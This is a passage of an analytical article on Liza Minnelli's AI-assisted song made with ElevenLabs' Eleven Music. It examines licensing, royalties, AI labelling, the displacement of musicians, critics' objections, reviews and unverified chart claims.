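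Under this formula, the payment does not depend on what users generate, so there is no need to trace a generated song to its influences, which is very difficult. But if a model trained this way had produced Minnelli's arrangement and millions of people had played the song, the songwriters whose music helped to make it possible would have received nothing extra.

Kobalt's email to its songwriters, which Billboard obtained, listed more modest uses than an album by famous performers: background music for brands, novelty songs and safe music for social media posts. The promised safeguards included "no identifiable soundalikes" and watermarking to monitor use, though ElevenLabs later said none of its audio had a watermark before June 2026.

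As a related safeguard, ElevenLabs' own terms ban prompts that name an artist, song, album or record label. Mashable's reviewer heard Duck Sauce's "Barbra Streisand" in the backing of Minnelli's track. Someone who wanted that sound would have had to describe the style without naming the record. Under the ordinary terms, they could not have included Minnelli's name in the prompt either.

Licensed training data also does not guarantee that every result is safe to release, because a model can produce something too close to an existing song even if its developer had permission to train on that song. ElevenLabs's August 2025 terms disclaimed any warranty that the music would not infringe someone's rights, and its October 2026 terms require users to check the music themselves before publishing it. "Rights-cleared" is therefore a stronger promise than ElevenLabs makes to ordinary customers.

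#### The Universal agreement

On 10 September 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced a multi-year licensing agreement with Universal Music Group, its first with a major label. A year earlier, Staniszewski had avoided saying whether the company was negotiating with the majors. The first product under the agreement will be a platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and new versions of songs by participating artists.

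Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, describes such agreements as a way for AI music companies to become paying customers of the record labels instead of being sued by them. The deal between UMG and ElevenLabs has no obvious bearing on who owns Minnelli's song. ElevenLabs says the new platform will be separate from its existing music products. The company does not mention the January album or the training of earlier models.

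### Streaming revenue and fees

ElevenLabs' promise of "all streaming revenue" means the company does not take a share. Spotify still keeps part of what it collects, and a distributor may charge a fee or a percentage. Minnelli may also share her income with Feinstein, Day or others who worked on the track, but no one has announced how they divide it.

The royalties are probably small. Spotify does not pay a fixed rate, but a common rough estimate is that a recording's owner receives $3 to $5 per thousand streams, so 100,000 streams would bring in $300 to $500 before any split. ElevenLabs gave up very little by leaving this money to the artists. Investors valued the company at $11 billion in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up*, and the publicity from an album with Minnelli and Art Garfunkel was probably worth far more to it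 than the royalties.

Songwriting income is more doubtful. Streaming services normally pay for the composition as well as the recording. Since October 2025, ASCAP and BMI, which collect performance royalties for songwriters, have accepted partly AI-generated compositions but not wholly AI-generated ones. If the music came entirely from the model and the words are only short phrases, this song's composition may not qualify. A human contribution to the melody or harmony could change that.

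Neither ElevenLabs nor Minnelli has disclosed any fee for her participation. Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and prominent critic of generative AI in the arts, told Mashable that nobody legitimate in the business partners with these companies for free and that "they pay these people a lot of money". Bateman was speaking about such partnerships in general and offered no evidence about Minnelli's contract, though her claim is plausible because companies usually pay celebrities to promote products. Minnelli could have received a large fee, a small one, a marketplace deal or only publicity for her memoir.

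### Credits and AI labels

ElevenLabs' standard terms in January required anyone distributing music from the model to credit the company with wording such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs". The credit had to be at least as prominent as the text around it. A separate agreement could have changed these requirements for the album's artists.

About 6,300 people voted in an online poll for Spotify to label AI-generated songs clearly and let listeners filter them out, according to NBC News. In September 2025 Spotify announced support for a new industry standard for credits, which lets a distributor state separately whether AI supplied the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. ElevenLabs' October 2026 terms make users responsible for following labelling rules when they release generated music.

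Press reports do not say what credits Spotify shows for Minnelli's song or whether it has an AI label. If her account is right, an accurate label would list AI for the instruments but not the vocals. That would be clearer than calling the whole song "AI-generated", but it would not confirm that the voice is real, because Spotify relies on information from artists and their distributors.

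## Minnelli's case for AI as a means of expression, and the response

Minnelli defends the song by distinguishing her voice from the music around it. In her statement for ElevenLabs' press release, she said that music is about "connection and emotional truth" and that she was interested in using her voice and new tools "in service of expression, not instead of it". She also said that the project respected the artist's voice, choices and ownership. In effect, she argues that a singer can use a music generator without giving up what matters in music.

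Two days later, Minnelli made a much broader claim in her own press release, EIN Presswire's *The release aligns with her memoir of the same title arriving March* (2026). She wrote that she was worried about technology's effect on human expression and had asked her "musical tribe" whether they could use AI without replacing anyone. She counted musicians, arrangers, conductors, session players and producers as artists, as well as singers. Her first statement holds if AI did not replace her own voice, but this one requires that it did not replace any of the people who usually make the music behind a singer.

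### How much the song expresses

According to EIN Presswire, the song's "phrasing, timing, and emotional direction" are unmistakably Minnelli's. If she recorded the vocal, she decided how to say each phrase, but a producer may have decided where it fell against the beat.

The song also gives her little to express. In *I Made My Own Lane*, a 2024 conversation with Michael Feinstein in Interview, Minnelli said that when she sings in a theatre she is "sharing my love with each individual person". That is hard to hear in a book title and a few shout-outs. But this is a weakness of the song, not necessarily of the method. She could have sung a whole ballad over a generated arrangement, and Art Garfunkel reads a longer and more personal text over his.

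### Microphones, piano rolls and final choices

Garfunkel said in ElevenLabs' press release that music has always changed with technology, "from microphones to multitrack recording", and that in this project "the human remains at the center".

The comparison is useful but incomplete, because microphones and multitrack machines record what somebody sings or plays, while Eleven Music supplies the notes and sounds. A drum machine is a closer precedent because it replaces a player, though somebody still has to program the rhythm.

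Older technology also put musicians out of work. Microphones made sound films possible, and thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their jobs when cinemas converted to sound in the late 1920s. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, partly because records were replacing live players on radio and in bars. The ban did not cover singers, so the labels recorded some of them with choirs instead of bands. The last big labels settled in 1944 and agreed to pay into a fund that hired musicians for free concerts. This history supports Garfunkel's point that music survives new machines, but it doesn't show that displaced musicians will be fine.

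A post by Art Garfunkel's team on his website also seems at odds with his statement. It describes the album as "created entirely through artificial intelligence" and its final recordings as "computationally generated". Taken literally, that would include his reading. The team may have been describing the album loosely, but the post gives a human a less central role than Garfunkel did.

Feinstein, who spent six years as an assistant to George Gershwin's brother Ira, told ElevenLabs that George was always interested in technology, and that people who see AI as a threat overlook what it can do with "art direction and guidance". George Gershwin made more than a hundred piano rolls, the punched paper rolls that operate player pianos. The rolls preserved his playing, but cafés with player pianos had less need for pianists.

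Feinstein added that AI may offer endless options but creators "have to make the final choices". Choosing is part of making music. In Interview, he recalled an orchestra rehearsal at which Minnelli stopped the band because a horn was off. The arranger couldn't hear it, but she was right. An ear like that would help anyone judging generated music.

Minnelli would find it harder to act on what she heard, though. A horn player can correct one note on request, but regenerating a passage in Eleven Music could also change the music around it. Someone who chooses between two finished tracks also contributes less than someone who shapes every section.

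### Who was replaced

If Minnelli recorded the vocal, AI did not replace the singer. It did take over the playing on the arrangement, and Minnelli comes close to conceding this. According to EIN Presswire, her team asked whether it could turn AI "on its head" by paying people to judge the quality of the music "as consultants versus actually playing". Musicians therefore advised on parts that they or others might otherwise have played, and some of them may have kept an income from the record.

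The number of jobs involved depends on the kind of record. A theatre song in Minnelli's usual style might need an arranger, a conductor and an orchestra, but one producer can make a deep-house track alone on a computer, using software instruments and ready-made drum sounds. On this song, AI therefore most plausibly replaced a dance producer, and perhaps a keyboard player. The press release does not describe any of the consultants as a dance producer.

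Minnelli's best example is a musician with Parkinson's disease who finds it hard to play but can easily guide the sound. Generated music could let that person control the result without another player's help. The musician could also direct someone else to play, as arrangers and producers often do. That would take longer and cost more, but it would employ two musicians instead of one.

She makes a similar point about age, writing that older artists must find new ways to contribute. This applies less well to her own spoken part, since she could speak just as easily over music made by people. Speaking a few lines is still easier for her than singing a show tune, as McNeil (2026), in *Liza Minnelli Tells All In Exclusive PEOPLE Interview*, describes her as a bit frail since she broke her back in 2014.

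Minnelli also says that everyone "is getting paid and receives equity". She does not name the consultants, give any sums or explain who paid them. "Equity" could mean a share in the recording, a share of its royalties or fair treatment. A share of the royalties might be worth very little. If 100,000 streams earned $300 to $500, ten people splitting that equally would get $30 to $50 each.

### Whether the song would have existed anyway

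One defence is that nobody lost work if the record would not otherwise have been made. This has some merit, because ElevenLabs put the album together to demonstrate its generator, so a version with a human-made arrangement would have had no place on it.

But Minnelli had other reasons to make music, including a memoir to promote. In July 2024, eighteen months before the song came out, she told *Interview* that she was "recording again" and producing with Feinstein and Sam Haskell. In the same conversation she imagined an album with Feinstein on which the strings would come in at the end, and said, "I believe in orchestrations." Money may not have been an obstacle, since she described her life as financially safe. All this makes it doubtful that she would have recorded nothing without AI, though it doesn't show that she planned a dance single.

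The effect on other musicians depends on what Minnelli would have done instead:

| Without Eleven Music | Who lost work because of AI | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A producer makes the dance track | The producer and any players | A budget, quote or offer from before the ElevenLabs deal |
| Minnelli speaks over a ready-made backing track | Whoever would have sold it, probably for a small fee | An early demo or a shortlist of tracks |
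| She releases a different song with a band | That band, unless the other song comes out anyway | Session bookings or recordings from 2024 and 2025 |
| She releases nothing | Nobody | A dated invitation from ElevenLabs and no earlier plans |

The consultants' fees matter too. Let H be what musicians would have earned from a human-made arrangement, p the chance that Minnelli would have commissioned one, and C what the consultants actually earned. The expected change in musicians' pay is:

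change = C − p × H

Suppose H is $6,000 and C is $2,000, which are invented figures because nobody has published the real ones. If there was a 20% chance of a human-made arrangement, musicians gained $800 on average ($2,000 − $1,200). If the chance was 80%, they lost $2,800 on average ($2,000 − $4,800). They break even if the chance was one in three. So even if AI replaced some playing, the project could have left musicians as a group better off, but only if the consultants earned a reasonable amount or a human-made arrangement was unlikely. The people who gained might also be different from those who lost.

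### Effects on musicians more widely

One song can't affect musicians' incomes much, but Minnelli offers hers as an example of how to use AI, so it matters what would happen if many artists followed it.

In December 2024 the consultancy PMP Strategy published a forecast for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators. The firm estimated that AI-generated music would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028 by replacing human work, with a cumulative loss of about €10 billion over five years. It expected generated music to account for around 20% of streaming revenue in 2028 and around 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply background tracks for films, advertisements and videos.

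These figures are projections rather than measured losses, and CISAC's members have an interest in stronger protection for creators. The forecast also concerns royalties more than the session fees that a player or arranger might lose on a record like Minnelli's.

Listening seemed to change more slowly. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer, using its own detection software, counted about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of new uploads, but they attracted only about 0.5% of streams. Deezer's count excludes songs with a human voice over a generated arrangement, the kind Minnelli says she made.

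Better evidence would come from musicians' bookings and invoices. Researchers could compare how these changed after AI generators became common, both for work that a generator can easily replace, such as library music and dance backing tracks, and for work that it can't, such as live performance. A fall in only the replaceable work would be good evidence of replacement. It would also help to know how many artists who use generated backing pay musicians to advise on it, as Minnelli says her team did.

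### The critics' objections

Ed Sheeran raised the objection about jobs in a 2023 interview with the American radio company Audacy, though he was not talking about Minnelli. He said that taking a job away from a human being was probably a bad thing, and that working is a large part of what people do in society. The defence that the song would not otherwise exist meets this objection if true, and Minnelli's use of paid consultants partly meets it. But advising usually takes fewer people than playing, so consultancy could not replace all the lost work if her method became normal.

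Justine Bateman, a filmmaker Mashable interviewed about the album, doubts that AI-generated work is art. She imagines someone mashing together three great chefs' meals, moulding the result into the shape of a chicken breast and putting it on a plate. She asks whether that person cooked it and whether they are a chef.

Bateman's comparison is too crude as a description of the technology, because a music model normally learns patterns from recordings rather than pasting pieces of them together. Recombining other people's work can also be art. House producers in 1980s Chicago built tracks from drum machines and fragments of disco records, and the arrangement on Minnelli's song imitates a style that grew out of their music. The comparison is more persuasive about effort and intention. A producer who samples a record has chosen that record and that moment, while someone who types "deep house"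 may not know where any particular sound comes from.

Bateman also told Mashable that such systems are made from "completely stolen work" 99.9% of the time. ElevenLabs, however, told NBC News that it had trained its music model entirely on licensed music. If that is true, the model used for Minnelli's song is one of the rare exceptions Bateman's figure allows for.

Licensing the source material would be like paying for the three meals, which makes the mixture honest but doesn't make the person who mixed them a cook.

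Bateman's third complaint is that AI companies pay artists to make the companies look legitimate to "everyone who is not a filmmaker, or a musician". This fairly describes what ElevenLabs stood to gain from Minnelli's name. A person can take a fee and still believe what she says, so the complaint doesn't show that Minnelli was insincere. But it is a reason to give little weight to her praise of the company in its own press release, and more to details that others could check, such as the consultants' names and pay.

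Mashable's reviewer questioned how much Minnelli had taken part in the production, noting that she had largely withdrawn from public life because of health problems. Coleman mentions that she performed a lip-sync on *RuPaul's Drag Race* in April 2025. Minnelli says that she weighed the decision very carefully, consulted her musicians and had "a helluva lot of fun", but she does not describe a recording session or name anything in the music that she changed. A small role would not be unusual, since many dance records feature a famous voice whose owner did little else. But it would weaken her claim that the project respected "the artist's choices", because most of the choices would have been someone else's.

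The Daily Beast placed the release in the context of wider opposition to AI, including a 2024 letter in which more than 200 musicians, among them Stevie Wonder and Billie Eilish, called for an end to an "assault on human creativity". The signatories also wrote that AI could advance creativity if people used it responsibly, and they asked developers not to build tools that replace human artists or deny them fair pay. Minnelli says almost the same thing. If she disagrees with them, it is over whether a generated arrangement with paid consultants meets that standard.

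### Reviews

Mashable's reviewer called the song "obnoxiously generic" and thought the album was more an advertisement than a work of art. The reviewer generally finds AI music soulless, which may have made a good review unlikely, but thought Demitri Lerios's instrumental could pass for human work in a film. The criticism of Minnelli's song is more credible because the reviewer could apparently enjoy music made with the same software.

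Amante, writing for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, liked the project more but was almost as critical of this track, calling it extremely simple, with little harmony, and comparing the backing to music in a clothes shop. Amante praised the generator's general quality and said it was useful for people who can't afford a studio or don't know music theory. That is a good argument for beginners using it, but a weaker one for a performer with Minnelli's contacts.

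Amante also thought AI had removed some of the human error from the music, such as the way a singer never repeats a refrain exactly. But producers copied one good take of a chorus throughout a song long before music generators existed.

The warmest response came from DNA Magazine, an Australian LGBTQIA+ publication, which praised Minnelli as "a legend who embraces the future". Its article mostly celebrates her and includes little about the music.

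### Fans

Reports that the song divided her fans are plausible but offer little evidence. TV Insider's *Liza Minnelli Divides Fans With AI in Her First Song in 13* makes the claim in its headline, but its short text quotes no fans. Coleman wrote that the connection with AI had "somewhat dampened" some people's excitement, also without quoting any of them. Soap Central's *The shout outs are all mine* described the reaction as mixed, drawing on the New York Post. The Soap Central article is a poor source because it prints a garbled paraphrase of Minnelli's Facebook post in quotation marks, changing "Hi Kids" to "Hello Children".

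Minnelli blamed "a few trolls", which confirms that some people had complained. Nobody seems to have counted the comments or surveyed her audience, so we can't tell what share of her fans objected.

### Streams and charts

Amante reported that the album's tracks had climbed "the major global charts", but named no chart, song or position. The article is also unreliable on figures. It credits the contributors with more than a billion listeners, but ElevenLabs' chief executive had said a billion streams, and one listener can account for thousands of streams.

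In the week of the release, DNA Magazine wrote that Minnelli was "back on the charts", also without naming a chart. The main weekly charts in Britain, the United States and Australia count from Friday to Thursday, so a song released on a Wednesday would have had only two days in its first chart week. The writer may have meant a download chart such as the one on iTunes, which changes throughout the day and can briefly rank a song highly in a small genre after modest sales. The phrase may also have been just a lively way of saying she had a new single.

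No published chart position or streaming total for the song seems to support either claim. This doesn't prove the song failed, but a company promoting its music generator would have had good reason to advertise a hit.

Other AI music has found large audiences without a famous name attached. The Velvet Sundown, a supposed indie band, had more than a million plays on Spotify before the people behind it admitted that AI had generated its tracks, according to NBC News. Several other acts that listeners suspect of being AI, including Breaking Rust and Sienna Rose, have reached millions of monthly listeners.

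### Minnelli's later interviews

Minnelli had called the song a "tease" for her book, but the song, ElevenLabs and AI are all absent from the written accounts of two major interviews about the book. McNeil's article for People, from 25 February, covers her marriages, her sobriety and her mother. Leib (2026), in *Liza Minnelli talks new memoir, famous parents, turning 80 and more*, summarizes the interview that *Good Morning America* broadcast on 10 March, the day the memoir came out. The broadcast may have included a question about the song or AI that Leib left out.

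Feinstein, who joined Minnelli on the programme, said Minnelli had decided to tell her own story because "otherwise, other people will tell the story". She had given a similar reason for working with ElevenLabs, that artists should own what they make, but Leib does not report either of them linking the two.
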